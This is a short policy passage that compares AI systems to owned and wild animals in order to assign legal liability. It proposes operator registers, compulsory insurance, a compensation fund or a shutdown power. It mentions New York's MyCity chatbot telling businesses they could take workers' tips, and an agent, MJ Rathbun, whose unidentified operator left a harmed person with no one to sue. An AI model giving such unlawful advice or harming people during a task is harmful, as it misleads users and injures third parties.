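AI systems can be compared to animals, some owned and some wild. The owner of a "Pomeranian" corrects its mistakes and compensates anyone it harms. A "pit bull" also needs closer regulation. Among wild animals, people largely tolerate foxes, but medieval communities eliminated wolves. New York's MyCity chatbot, which told businesses that they could take a share of their workers' tips, is a Pomeranian because the city remains responsible for it.

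The museum agent would be a Pomeranian too. MJ Rathbun is harder to classify, because it had an owner whom Shambaugh could not identify. Dog law deals with strays by requiring collars or licences, and an equivalent for AI agents would be a register linking each agent's accounts to its operator. This would have given Shambaugh someone to sue without making MJ Rathbun a legal person. A register would not help if the operator had died or gone bankrupt. For those cases, lawmakers would need compulsory insurance, a public compensation fund or a power to shut the agent down.
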